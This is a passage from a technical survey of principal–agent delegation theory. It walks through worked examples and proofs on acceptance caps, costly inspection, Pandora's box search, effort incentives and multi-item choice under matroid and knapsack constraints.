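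The proof of the first guarantee splits the best menu's payoff into two parts. Suppose there is no outside option, and let u be the largest bias on the best menu. The agent always gets at least u, because he could take the option with that bias and no option has a negative value. So if he takes an option with bias b, it is worth at least u − b to the principal. Let B be the expected value of u − b, and let S be the rest of her expected payoff.

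- **A cap at u secures S.** The agent gets at least as much as before, and the bias of his new choice is at most u. The principal therefore loses at most u − b in each case, or B on average.
- **A cap at u − B/2 secures B/2.** Choices with a higher bias than this contribute at most B/2 to B, so the others contribute at least B/2. The cap may also admit options that the best menu leaves out. If these give the agent at least u, whatever he chooses is worth at least B/2 to the principal. If they give him less, they do not tempt him away from the choices that contribute to B.

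The second step uses independence because it sets the additional options to their worst values for the principal while leaving the probabilities of the other options unchanged. The two steps together show that S + B is at most three times the principal's payoff under the better cap.

No better factor holds in general. In the example that proves this, the best menu has three options. Two are each worth 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and the third is always worth 0.01. Any cap that admits more than one of these options also admits a decoy, which draws the agent away from at least one useful option. The expected value is 0.0297 under the best menu and about 0.01 under the best cap.

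A random outside option can make caps perform much worse. The assumption is natural for a shop choosing which fixed-price products to stock, because a customer may find something better elsewhere. For the shop, a cap means stocking every product above a certain price. Khodabakhsh and colleagues give an example where the best cap earns only a share of order 1/n of the best menu's payoff. However, when the best menu contains ten options, their example requires a value more than a billion times as large as that menu's payoff. The bound in terms of ρ shows that caps do badly only when the best menu depends on such large, rare values.

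### Getting closer to the best menu

When values are independent, *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* improves on the factor of three with an algorithm that can come as close to the best menu as the principal likes.

Rounding the numbers is the usual way to speed up a search for a good menu, but it is risky here because a tiny change in the agent's payoffs can make him switch from a valuable option to a worthless one. The paper shows that near-ties matter little because the best menu has a property called *utility alignment*. For any level U, let q be the probability that the agent gets at most U from the best menu. The principal's average payoff in those cases is at most twice her overall average, so they contribute at most a share 2q of her total. For example, the worst 10% of cases for the agent contribute at most 20%.

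To see why, let X be the principal's average payoff in the cases where the agent gets at most U. Suppose she removes every option with a bias above U − X/2. When the agent gets at most U, each removed option was worth less than X/2 to her, so the remaining options account for at least half of X. When the agent gets more than U from a remaining option, that option is worth more than X/2 to her. The shorter menu therefore gives her at least X/2, and so does the best menu.

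The following example approaches the limit of two. Option 1 is worth 1 to the principal with probability 0.9, and 0.8 otherwise, and the agent's bias towards it is 9.1. Option 2 is worth 10 to her with probability 0.1, and nothing otherwise, and the agent has no bias towards it. The best menu allows both options and gives her an average payoff of 1.072. In the worst 10% of cases for the agent, option 1 is worth only 0.8 to her, so he takes option 2 if it is worth 10. Her average payoff in those cases is 1.72, about 1.6 times her overall average. More extreme versions of the example push this ratio towards two.

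The algorithm can therefore focus on cases where the agent does well. Two independent options rarely both give him a payoff in the same narrow band near the top, so it can estimate probabilities by addition. It guesses the boundaries that divide the agent's payoff under the best menu into M roughly equally likely bands. For each guess, it looks for a menu that fits these bands and has a high estimated value to the principal, giving little weight to the lowest bands. It then calculates each menu's actual value to the principal and keeps the best.

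The method also works when the biases are random but independent of the values, or when the agent has an outside option worth nothing to the principal. The shortfall from the best menu is then of order 1/√M instead of log M/M. The method does not extend to correlated values, for which Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that approximating the best menu to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard.

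The improvement is mainly theoretical. In the basic case, the proven guarantee exceeds one third only when M is at least 45, and the bound on the running time then grows like n⁹¹. A principal with twenty options would do better to try all roughly one million menus, because the payoff from each menu is easy to compute.

### How inspection keeps the agent honest

In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, the principal can pay a cost cᵢ to learn the value of option i. She may inspect several options or take one without inspecting it. Consulting the agent may also carry a fixed fee, which she can avoid by searching alone. Her problem is then a variant of Weitzman's search problem.

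Suppose the manager can pay 4 to test whether the premium machine suits the work. She promises to buy the basic machine if the operator asks for it. If he asks for the premium one, she will test it and buy nothing if it fails. He then asks for the premium machine only when it is suitable, since otherwise he would end up with neither. She therefore pays for a test a quarter of the time and expects 8 − ¼ × 4 = 7.

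Without the operator, she could pay for the test every time, for an expected payoff of 8 − 4 = 4, but she would do better to buy the premium machine untested, for an expected payoff of 5. Consulting him is therefore worthwhile if it costs her less than 2.

The principal has to commit to inspecting as well as to refusing. Once the operator asks for the premium machine, the manager can infer that it is suitable, and she would save 4 by skipping the test. If he expects her to skip it, he will always ask for the premium machine.

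She could save money by testing at random. If she tests 54% of his requests for the premium machine, requesting an unsuitable one gives him 0.46 × 30 = 13.8 on average, slightly less than the 14 he gets from the basic machine. Her expected payoff rises to 7.46. Random testing deters him because he would lose the basic machine if caught. An agent with no acceptable option has nothing to lose, so only certain inspection would deter him. Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider only deterministic rules and leave randomised ones for later work.

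### What the principal can secure when inspection is costly

The principal again cannot reach the full-information benchmark, because it leaves out inspection costs. Suppose there are a hundred options, each worth 100 to the principal with probability 1/100 and otherwise nothing. The benchmark is 63.4. If each inspection costs 62.8, a principal who inspects at least one option keeps less than 1 on average. If she inspects nothing, an agent who always prefers the same option can get her to accept it whatever it is worth, so she gets at most 1 on average. With more options, her share of the benchmark falls towards zero.

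Hajiaghayi and colleagues therefore compare her payoff with that of the best rule she could use without knowing the agent's preferences, when she faces the agent who is worst for her. Consulting the agent and searching alone can each fall far short of this standard:

- Suppose a hundred options are each worth 1 with probability 1/100, and an inspection costs 0.02. On her own, the principal would pay more for an inspection than she could expect to gain, so she takes an option unseen and expects 0.01. If she inspects only what the agent proposes, she expects about 0.62.
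- Suppose each option is worth 1 half the time and otherwise nothing, and an inspection costs 1. Inspecting a proposal then never pays, but taking an option unseen gives her 1/2.

When consulting the agent is free, the principal can guarantee herself at least a third of the best rule's payoff by choosing between two simple policies. One is to take the option with the highest expected value without inspecting it. The other is to inspect whatever the agent proposes and accept it if its value minus the inspection cost passes a threshold. An agent with nothing acceptable gains nothing by making a proposal, and the model assumes that he then makes none, so the principal has nothing to inspect.

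The proof compares both policies with an upper bound on the principal's expected payoff under any rule. Let D be the expected value of the highest xᵢ − cᵢ, counting it as zero when it is negative. If the principal takes option i after inspecting it, or after inspecting one that costs at least as much to inspect, her payoff is at most xᵢ − cᵢ. These cases contribute at most D to her expected payoff.

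In the remaining cases, the agent may prefer options that cost less to inspect. He then steers the principal to the option with the lowest inspection cost that he can get her to take on these terms, regardless of its value. On average, she then gets at most the highest expected value of any single option. The best rule therefore earns at most this expected value plus D. She can secure the expected value by taking the option that has it without inspecting it, and by the prophet inequality, she can secure half of D with a threshold.

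If all inspections cost the same, the two policies secure half of the best rule's payoff. If some message leads the principal to take an option without inspection, an agent who likes that option will always send that message. Otherwise, she always pays for at least one inspection. Her payoff is therefore at most the larger of the two parts instead of their sum.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues also give an example in which their method earns only about a third of the best rule's payoff. Two options are free to inspect, and each is worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. A third is always worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect. The best rule inspects the first two and, if both are worthless, takes the third without inspecting it, for an expected payoff of 2.97. Their method takes an option unseen, for an expected payoff of 1, because it uses the threshold policy's guarantee, which is just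 under 1, to evaluate that policy. The threshold policy's actual expected payoff is 1.99, so a principal who compared actual expected payoffs would lose only a third of the best rule's payoff.

If consulting the agent costs a fraction α of D, and α is below 1/2, the principal can secure a share of

(1 − 2α)/(3 − 4α)

by choosing the better of the threshold policy and searching alone. This is 31% when the fee is a tenth of D, 25% when it is a quarter and 14% when it is two fifths.

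If the fee is at least D − P, where P is the most the principal could earn by searching alone, then searching alone guarantees her half of the best rule's payoff. In practice the guarantee is slightly lower, because her best search is NP-hard to find and she has to approximate it. The printed theorem states a guarantee of slightly more than half and requires a fee of only D − 2P, but the proof supports the weaker claim given here.

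When P is less than half of D, the two results don't cover fees between D/2 and D − P. Hajiaghayi and colleagues left open whether the principal can efficiently find a rule that secures a constant share for fees in this range.

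## When searching costs the agent effort

In the models so far, the agent sees his options without effort, and any costs come from the principal's inspection of proposals. An agent who must spend effort to examine each option also has to decide which to examine first and when to stop. The acceptance rule affects both decisions, and if it is too strict, the agent may not search at all.

### Weitzman's boxes

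The standard model of costly search has a single searcher and no agent. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, calls the searcher Pandora and gives her several closed boxes. Box i contains an unknown reward vᵢ, independent of the others, and costs cᵢ to open. She opens boxes one at a time, stops whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

Weitzman gives each box a *reservation price* zᵢ, defined by

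E[(vᵢ − zᵢ)⁺] = cᵢ.

If Pandora already holds a reward of zᵢ, opening box i would improve on it by E[(vᵢ − zᵢ)⁺] on average. This equals the cost of opening the box, so she is indifferent between opening it and stopping. Her best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

This order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. This version omits Weitzman's delays and interest, which do not change the order.

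On its own, alpha is worth 62.5 after costs and omega only 28. But alpha's reservation price is 70 and omega's is 140, so the department should develop omega first. It then expects 78, compared with 75 if it starts with alpha. Starting with omega is better because omega succeeds one time in five, and the department then avoids spending 15 on alpha. If it starts with alpha, it will still develop omega, even when alpha yields a saving of 100.

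A box's reservation price depends only on its cost and on the rewards above that price, so making the bad outcomes worse does not change when the searcher should open it. Weitzman concludes that the searcher should often investigate unlikely but very valuable opportunities early.

### Options that may turn out to be infeasible

Kleinberg and Kleinberg use a special case of this problem for delegation. In their *binary model*, everyone knows the list of options and what each would be worth, but not which ones are feasible. For instance, an industry may have a few standard ways to structure a merger, some of which will not work for a particular pair of companies. Option i is feasible with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, and the agent can find out only by testing it, which takes effort cᵢ. A feasible option is worth xᵢ to the principal and yᵢ to the agent.

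The principal sees only the proposal, not the tests. Kleinberg and Kleinberg subtract the cost of testing from her payoff as well as the agent's, because they treat it as waste that she also cares about. They assume that the agent finds every option worth testing, so cᵢ is at most pᵢyᵢ.

If the principal searched for herself, the reservation price of option i would be

zᵢ = xᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ.

The second term is the average amount spent on testing per success. The agent pays the same costs but cares about y, so he ranks options by

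wᵢ = yᵢ − cᵢ/pᵢ.

The agent tests the acceptable options in this order and proposes the first feasible one. The principal can remove options from his list but cannot reorder the rest.

Suppose there are two options, each feasible with probability 1/2 and costing 1 to test. Option 1 is worth 10 to the principal and 4 to the agent, and option 2 is worth 4 to her and 10 to him. Her reservation prices are 8 and 2, and his are 2 and 8, so she would test option 1 first and he would test option 2 first.

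| Who searches, and what the principal accepts | Order of tests | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, either option | 2, then 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Agent, only option 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent, only option 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| *Principal, for herself* | 1, then 2 | 4.5 | – |

When the principal searches for herself, she pays 1 to test option 1 and gets 10 half the time. Otherwise, she pays another 1 to test option 2 and gets 4 half the time. Her expected payoff is −1 + 5 + ½ × (−1 + 2) = 4.5. If the principal delegates and accepts either option, the agent tests option 2 first, and her expected payoff falls to −1 + 2 + ½ × (−1 + 5) = 3. If she accepts only option 1, she expects 4, or 89% of the 4.5 she expects from searching herself.

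According to the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a 2004 paper by Postl was among the first to apply Weitzman's boxes to delegation. Postl's paper gives a condition under which the principal loses nothing by delegating a search of two boxes with equal costs, but that condition evidently fails here.

### Why the principal can still secure half

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's Theorem 6 states that some acceptance rule in the binary model always secures at least half of what the principal would get, net of costs, by searching for herself. The proof replaces each option's value with a *capped value*,

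κᵢ = min(vᵢ, zᵢ),

where vᵢ is xᵢ if the option is feasible and 0 otherwise. They take this step from earlier work by Robert Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl.

In the example, capping reduces the value of a feasible option 1 from 10 to 8 and that of a feasible option 2 from 4 to 2. Tests then count as free. This gives the right average because half of all tests succeed, so a cost of 1 per test is equivalent on average to a cost of 2 per success. The principal's own search is worth ½ × 8 + ¼ × 2 = 4.5, as before. Unrestricted delegation is worth ½ × 2 + ¼ × 8 = 3, and accepting only option 1 is worth ½ × 8 = 4.

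The two ways of counting agree only if the searcher adopts every feasible option that the search finds. If a search finds a feasible option and discards it, the capped values leave out the cost of finding it. In general, therefore,

E[value of the selected option − all testing costs] ≤ E[capped value of the selected option].

The inequality holds for any rewards, not just binary ones. The reservation price zᵢ is defined so that the cost cᵢ equals the average of (vᵢ − zᵢ)⁺. The searcher decides whether to open a box before seeing its contents, so her expected payoff stays the same if we replace cᵢ with this excess whenever she opens box i. A box she opens and selects then contributes vᵢ minus the excess, which is κᵢ, and a box she opens but does not select contributes at most zero.

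The half guarantee now follows in four steps:

1. The principal's own search is worth at most the expected value of the highest κᵢ.
2. She sets a threshold θ at the median of the highest κᵢ, and accepts a feasible option only if its reservation price zᵢ passes θ.
3. The agent tests the acceptable options in order of wᵢ and stops at the first feasible one. Every later option has a w no higher than the value he has already found, so testing it would cost him at least as much as he could expect to gain. He discards nothing feasible, so the principal's expected payoff equals the expected capped value of what he proposes.
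4. A gambler who sees the capped values in the agent's order and takes the first to pass θ gets the same amount. By the prophet inequality, this is at least half of the expected highest κᵢ.

As before, whether passing θ should mean exceeding it or just reaching it may depend on ties. In the example, the highest capped value is 8 half the time and otherwise 2 or 0. A threshold between 2 and 8 therefore gives the best rule, which is to accept only option 1.

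The principal applies her threshold to an option's reservation price zᵢ rather than its value xᵢ, so she may refuse an option worth 10 and accept one worth 6. If the first costs 4 to test and the second costs 1, and each is feasible half the time, their reservation prices are 2 and 4. She needs to know the costs and probabilities but not yᵢ, as long as the agent is willing to test every option.

No deterministic rule can guarantee more than half, because the safe and ambitious projects fit the binary model with testing costs of zero.

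### When the agent can test only a few options

Suppose there are m options but the agent has time to test only n of them. Reservation prices may then give the wrong order even for a principal searching alone. Option A is worth 100 to her and feasible with probability 0.1, and option B is worth 20 and feasible with probability 0.9. Each costs 1 to test. A has the higher reservation price, 90 against about 18.9, so she should test it first if she can test both. If she can test only one, she should choose B, which gives her 17 on average after the testing cost, instead of 9.

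With more options, the best search may be very complicated, because each result can affect which test to run next. Kleinberg and Kleinberg avoid this by fixing a list of n options in advance. A theorem by Asadpour and Nazerzadeh implies that the best such list has an expected highest capped value of at least 1 − 1/e of what the best flexible search can achieve. If the principal accepts only options on the list, the agent can test all of them and the limit no longer matters. Theorem 6 then secures half, so she gets at least

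½(1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.316

of the net value of her own best search under the same limit. An efficient algorithm can find a suitable list with an arbitrarily small further loss.

### When a test can have more than two results

The half guarantee depends heavily on the binary assumption. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) lets each option have any number of possible values, as when a recruitment agency interviews a candidate to learn how good they are. The cost still counts against both parties, but the agent may now pass over an option that is good for the principal and keep searching at her expense.

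One example has n identical candidates. When n = 100, each interview costs 0.995. A candidate is worth 100 to the principal with probability 1/100, and otherwise nothing. Independently, the candidate is worth 20,000 to the agent with probability 1/20,000, and otherwise nothing. An interview is therefore worth 1 on average to either party, just above its cost.

A principal who searched for herself would stop at the first candidate worth 100 and expect a payoff of about 0.317 after costs. If she delegates and refuses candidates who are worth nothing to her, the agent gains only 0.01 on average from an interview, so he doesn't hold any. To get him to search, she has to accept the candidates he likes even when they are worthless to her.

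He then keeps interviewing after he finds someone worth 100 to her, because that person is usually worth nothing to him. If she lets him consider all hundred candidates, she loses about 36 on average. She does best to allow only one, which gives her about 0.005, or 1.6% of the benchmark. As the number of candidates n grows, with the other numbers suitably adjusted, her share of the benchmark falls in proportion to 1/n.

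The identical candidates resemble repeated draws from a single distribution, each requiring effort from the agent. Kleinberg and Kleinberg left open a version of that problem with no fixed limit on the number of draws. The example suggests that a constant guarantee for that version would need further assumptions about the agent's values.

Lowering both parties' testing costs doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Bechtel and colleagues, each party's cost is only 1/√n of the original, yet the principal's share of the original benchmark still falls towards zero as n grows. By allowing about √n of the options, she can secure roughly √n/e, while the benchmark is of order n^(3/4), so her share falls like 1/n^(1/4). The example therefore supports only a slower decline than the 1/√n rate they state.

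### If the principal pays for every test

An employer may cover all the costs of interviewing, including candidates' travel. Bechtel and colleagues call this the *free-agent model*. The principal can now be strict, because even a small chance of finding an acceptable option is enough to make the agent search. But the agent has no reason to keep search costs down.

Suppose there are 10,000 options. Each is worth 100 to the principal with probability 1/100 and nothing otherwise, and each test costs her 0.8. If she searched herself, she would stop at the first success. That would take about 100 tests on average and cost her about 80, so her expected net payoff would be about 20.

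An agent who pays nothing to search may test every option the principal allows, hoping to find an acceptable one he likes better. If he does, and she accepts any success among the allowed options, she should allow only 23 options, and her expected payoff is just 2.24. Bechtel and colleagues prove that no constant share is possible in this model, and that in the worst case the share falls at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4).

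Lower testing costs do help the principal here. If the agent can test options at half the price she would have paid, perhaps because the agent has more experience, she can always secure half of her original benchmark. That benchmark is no more than a threshold T plus the total expected excess over T, minus the cost of testing every option whose reservation price is at least T. With T set at the median of the highest capped value, a threshold rule secures at least half of the first two amounts, and she pays only half of the third. In the example, a cost of 0.4 per test would let her allow 92 options and expect about 23.5.

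### Sharing the cost

The principal does better still if she can decide in advance how much of each test the agent pays for. Bechtel and colleagues let her set his share anywhere from nothing to the full cost, so she can't make him pay her on top of that. For an employer, this might mean reimbursing different shares of the travel expenses for different candidates.

In the example with a hundred candidates, the principal can now accept only those worth 100 to her. An interview brings the agent 0.01 on average under this rule, so she charges him 0.01 and pays the remaining 0.985. He then gains nothing on average from an interview, but if he breaks ties in her favour, he searches until he finds an acceptable candidate. Her expected payoff is about 0.95, three times what she would get by searching alone and bearing the full cost.

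Sometimes the agent expects to gain more from a test than it costs. The principal then charges him the full cost of testing, including any unnecessary tests. In the example with two options, she can accept only option 1 and let him pay for the test. He still gains 1 on average, and she gets 5, more than the 4.5 she would get on her own.

If some options call for a partial charge and others for the full cost, the principal restricts the agent to the better of the two groups and loses at most another factor of two. Bechtel and colleagues prove that she can secure at least 1/8 of the benchmark this way, even when she may choose several options subject to a matroid constraint. In some cases, she can get only slightly more than half of the benchmark.

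The partial charges have to be exact. If the principal charged slightly less than 0.01 per interview, an agent who had found a candidate he did not care about would keep looking for a better one, and if she charged slightly more, he would never start. She therefore needs to know the distribution of his values, whereas the threshold in the binary model does not depend on that distribution. Without that knowledge, her guaranteed share can again fall towards zero as the number of options grows. Bechtel and colleagues leave open whether lotteries could improve their results in general.

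### Accepting a harmful project to reward effort

In these search models the agent chooses which options to test. He may also choose how hard to look for undiscovered projects. Armstrong and Vickers study this in their 2008 working paper, and their published article also covers an agent who must invest effort to discover a project.

Suppose the agent finds one project with probability e if he exerts effort that lowers his payoff by 2e². Half of all projects are worth 4 to the principal and 1 to him, and the other half are worth −1 to her and 3 to him. If finding a project is worth g to him on average, he chooses e = g/4.

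| What the principal accepts | Value of a find to the agent | Probability of a find | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only projects that benefit her | 0.5 | 1/8 | 0.25 |
| Every project | 2 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

The principal triples her payoff by accepting the harmful projects. She loses 1 when the agent proposes one, but the prospect of finding one makes him search four times as hard, and he also finds more of the good ones. She has to commit to accepting them, because once he has proposed a harmful project she would rather refuse it. If he expects a refusal, the probability of a find drops back to 1/8.

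In Armstrong and Vickers's model, when the agent already has his projects, the principal refuses some that would benefit her, as if she cared less about his payoff than she does. This bias may reverse when he has to search for projects, so that she acts as if she cared more about his payoff than she does.

Their full model runs over time. Projects arrive at random at a rate h, and maintaining that rate costs the agent c(h) per unit of time. He accepts the first permitted project worth at least U to him, where U is also what he expects from searching in the best way. His effort satisfies

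h c′(h) − c(h) = δU,

where δ is his discount rate. If c(h) = ah², for instance, the left side is also ah², so the principal would have to quadruple his expected payoff to double his effort. He searches harder when U is larger because each delay then costs him more. A stricter rule lowers both U and h. Armstrong and Vickers leave open whether the principal could do better by letting the rule depend on how long he has searched, for example by setting a deadline.

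An agent may work harder still if the principal gives up control altogether. According to Armstrong and Vickers, Aghion and Tirole showed in 1997 that a principal may do best to give the agent full authority to decide, because he then has more reason to develop projects and gather information about them, though she loses control over the choice. Armstrong and Vickers also cite Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's finding that a boss who can see what each project is worth may approve some poor ones to keep a subordinate searching. In the example, accepting every project amounts to giving the agent full authority. This works because the harmful projects do limited damage. If each lowered her payoff by more than 3, she would do better to refuse them.

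### Effort to learn the state

The agent in Holmström's model knows the state from the start. Ball and Gao study an agent who must work to learn it, such as an adviser who has to research a policy before recommending it. The agent's effort determines the probability e that he learns the state. If he fails, he knows no more than the principal.

The problem is simplest when the agent has no bias. Suppose the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, losses are squared distances, and the effort needed to succeed with probability e reduces his payoff by e²/16. He then chooses e equal to eight times his gain from knowing the state.

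If the principal allows every decision, an uninformed agent takes 0.5 and loses 0.0833 on average, while an informed one loses nothing. The agent therefore learns the state with probability 0.67, and the principal's expected loss is 0.0278. If she instead forbids everything strictly between 0.3 and 0.7, an uninformed agent has to take 0.3 or 0.7 and loses 0.1233 on average. An informed one loses only 0.0053 on average, because the ban affects him only when the state is between 0.3 and 0.7. Learning the state now reduces his expected loss by 0.118, so he learns it with probability 0.94, and the principal's expected loss falls to 0.0119.

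Ball and Gao credit Szalay (2005) with showing that such a gap can be optimal when the two parties want the same thing. They extend the result to a biased agent. If his bias is small, the best delegation set has a cap on high decisions and a gap around the decision he would prefer if he remained uninformed.

A small bias can even benefit the principal. In the example, both parties would want a decision of 0.5 without further information, but an unbiased agent who learns nothing takes a decision 0.2 away from that. The gap is therefore as bad for the principal as for the agent.

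If he has a bias of 0.01, his uninformed ideal is 0.51, and she can shift the gap up so that it runs from 0.31 to 0.71. He is still 0.2 from his ideal when he learns nothing, so he works just as hard. But if he breaks the tie between the two ends in her favour, he takes 0.31, which is only 0.19 from her ideal. His informed decisions are now 0.01 too high for her, but the small loss from this is outweighed, and her expected loss falls slightly, from 0.0119 to 0.0118. With a gap of this width, a bias above about 0.022 would leave her worse off than no bias.

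Ball and Gao prove that, for a range of effort costs, the principal prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one. This is another exception to the idea that she should want an agent whose preferences are as close to hers as possible, though the improvement in the example is only about 1%.

When the bias is large, the best set of permitted decisions may be an interval, provided that the effect of additional rewards for learning the state on the agent's effort diminishes fast enough. If learning the state takes a lot of effort, the principal may instead permit an interval plus a single higher decision that both parties consider too high in every state. The agent takes this decision only when he learns that the state is very high, because he then prefers it to the top of the interval. Permitting it gives him another reason to learn the state, and this can benefit the principal more than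 the decision harms her.

### When restrictions reduce motivation

These models assume that the agent responds to a rule only because of what it lets him gain, but people may also resent being restricted. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) tested this in a laboratory game. The principal decided whether to impose a minimum performance requirement, and the agent then chose how much to do for her. Most agents did less when she imposed the requirement, and most of these agents said they saw it as a sign of distrust. The effect on the principal's payoff did not move steadily in one direction.

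A requirement of this kind resembles a threshold rule because it rules out only the choices that are worst for the principal. Armstrong and Vickers cite the experiment and note that their model leaves out any such loss of motivation. That loss could change which rule is best. In the example with two options, accepting only option 1 gives the principal 4 and accepting either gives her 3. If the restriction made the agent search less than three quarters of the time, the principal would do better to accept either option.

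It is less clear how common this reaction is outside the laboratory. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues looked for hidden costs of explicit incentives in a field experiment with nearly 3,000 households and found little support for them. But they studied incentives such as conditional rewards and punishments, so their results are only indirect evidence about agents whose choices a principal restricts.

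## Choosing several items at once

A firm that hires through a recruitment agency may want a whole team instead of one person. The agent then proposes a set of items, and the principal accepts or refuses the set as a whole. For each of them, the value of a set is the sum of their own values for its items. The benchmark is the expected value of the best set the principal could choose if she saw every item.

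The principal usually cannot have every item she likes. A budget, a number of vacancies or a physical limit determines which sets of items are *feasible*, and how much she can secure depends on the kind of limit.

### Matroids and budgets

A constraint is *downward-closed* if every feasible set stays feasible when items are removed. A budget is the standard example. Computer scientists call it a *knapsack* constraint, in which each item has a weight and the total weight may not exceed a fixed capacity.

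A *matroid* is a downward-closed constraint in which, whenever one feasible set has more items than another, some item from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without violating the constraint. "At most k items" is a matroid, because any item can be added to a set with fewer than k items. Shin describes a mayor who wants to connect several cities and relies on an expert who knows what each road would cost. The sets of roads that contain no closed loop also form a matroid.

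A knapsack is generally not a matroid. An item of weight 3 fills a knapsack of capacity 3, and so do two items of weights 1 and 2. The second set has more items, but neither of them fits beside the heavy one. A single bad item in a knapsack can therefore displace several good ones, whereas in a matroid it displaces at most one.

### Rules that withstand the worst order

Bechtel and Dughmi call their version of the problem *delegated stochastic probing*. An outer constraint limits which items the agent may examine, for example by capping the number of candidates an agency can interview, and an inner constraint limits which sets the principal can choose.

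Suppose first that the agent can examine every item. Bechtel and Dughmi start from a gambler who may keep several of the items that arrive. A *greedy* gambler decides in advance which sets are acceptable, and every subset of an acceptable set must also be acceptable. This decision can depend on the items' values, for example by requiring each to pass a threshold. The gambler takes each arriving item if it forms an acceptable set with those already taken.

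If such a gambler secures a fraction α of the benchmark against the almighty adversary, the principal can secure α by announcing the same list:

1. The greedy gambler never passes over an item that fits, and so finishes with a *maximal* acceptable set, one to which nothing acceptable can be added. The adversary can choose the order that leads to the least valuable of these sets.
2. The agent also proposes a maximal set, because he gains from every item he adds.
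3. His proposal is therefore worth at least as much to the principal as what the gambler gets.

Feldman, Svensson and Zenklusen had already found suitable rules for gamblers. Bechtel and Dughmi use these rules to obtain guarantees of 1/4 for matroids, about 0.086 for knapsacks, and 1/(2e), or about 0.184, for *matchings*, such as assignments of workers to jobs in which nobody appears twice. For matroids, the rule tries to take each item about half as often as the benchmark would, which leaves room for a given item at least half the time. Multiplying these two halves gives the guarantee of 1/4.

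If the agent can examine only some of the items, the principal can again restrict him to a fixed list, as in costly search. When the outer constraint is also a matroid, this reduces her guarantee by at most the same factor of 1 − 1/e, from 1/4 to 0.158. Any improvement on the 1/4 would raise the new guarantee in proportion, because the two factors are separate.

### Where the exact match ends

When the principal chooses one item, she gets exactly what a gambler with the same threshold would get. In *Delegated Choice with Combinatorial Constraints* (2025), Banihashem, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and Shin give each item its own threshold and prove that this match holds for matroids and for no other downward-closed constraint.

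The reason is the classical result that, in a matroid, going through the items from best to worst and taking each one that still fits gives the feasible set with the highest total value. An agent who wants the highest total y can therefore go down his own ranking and take every item that passes its threshold and fits, just as a gambler who sees the items in that order does.

An example with five items shows how the match fails elsewhere. Any set of up to three items is feasible, except a set of three that contains both items 1 and 2.

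| Item | Value to the principal | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1/6 |

Suppose all five pass their thresholds. A gambler who sees them in the agent's order takes items 1 and 2, for a total of 2, and then has to stop. The agent can look ahead. Items 1 and 2 would give him 0.83, but items 1, 3 and 4 give him 0.95, so he proposes those and the principal gets 1.2. (The thesis names items 1, 4 and 5 as his choice. They would give him only 0.87, though the principal would still get 1.2.)

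This does not contradict Bechtel and Dughmi's results for knapsacks and matchings. As Hajiaghayi and Shin point out, those results guarantee only that the principal does at least as well as the gambler, not that the two end up with the same items. The comparison is also with a gambler who faces the items in the worst order. An almighty adversary could show items 1, 3 and 4 first, and then the gambler too would get 1.2 or less.

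When the principal can accept at most k items, her share of the benchmark approaches 1 as k grows, with a shortfall of order at most √(log k / k). She can achieve this with a single threshold for all items, set so that slightly fewer than k pass on average. Usually no more than k items then pass, so the agent proposes all of them and his preferences don't affect the outcome.

With k = 100, for instance, the principal could let 80 items pass on average. If the items are independent and there are no ties, the chance that more than 100 pass is less than 2%, and she gets at least 78% of the benchmark. An agent with strongly opposed interests can do much more harm to a principal who chooses one item than to one who chooses a hundred.

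### An agent who has seen everything

Under general downward-closed constraints, a gambler cannot guarantee any fixed share of the benchmark. In *Beyond matroids*, Rubinstein (2016) credits the proof to Babaioff, Immorlica and Robert Kleinberg. The proof uses items divided into groups, where the gambler may keep items from only one group.

In a small version, there are 3,125 groups of five items, and each item is worth 1 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise. At least one group almost certainly contains four valuable items, and there is a 63% chance that some group contains five. The benchmark is therefore about 4.63.

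The gambler commits to a group by taking its first item. That item is worth at most 1, and at most four more will arrive from the same group, each worth 1/5 on average. The gambler's expected total is therefore at most 1.8 under any rule. With groups of ten, success probabilities of 1/10 and ten billion groups, the benchmark is about 9.63, but the gambler's expected total is at most 1.9.

A principal with an informed agent does far better. She announces that she will accept any feasible set worth at least 4 in total. The agent has seen all the groups, so he can almost always find such a set, and he has to propose one to get anything. She gets about 86% of the benchmark, even if he dislikes the best groups. The gambler cannot use this rule because he must decide on the first item of a group before he knows the group's total.

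For n items each worth 0 or 1, Rubinstein found a rule that secures a share of order 1/log n. Zhang (2026) shows in *Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems* that for arbitrary values, the best share a gambler can guarantee in the worst fixed order is of order log log n / (log n)².

In the difficult cases, many small items arrive before the few large ones. Taking enough of the small items largely determines which large ones will still fit, and waiting for the large ones means losing the small ones. Choosing the order helps because the gambler can make the most important decisions first. But Zhang proves that even then the best share is of order log log n / log n, which still falls towards zero as n grows. The principal therefore does better because the agent has seen all the values, which no choice of order can replace.

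The gambler can become more demanding after doing well early, whereas the principal has to announce her whole rule beforehand. For downward-closed constraints, however, the principal's ability to judge a complete set is worth more than the gambler's ability to adapt. This result depends on the agent seeing every item before he proposes. An agent who searched online would face much the same difficulty as the gambler.

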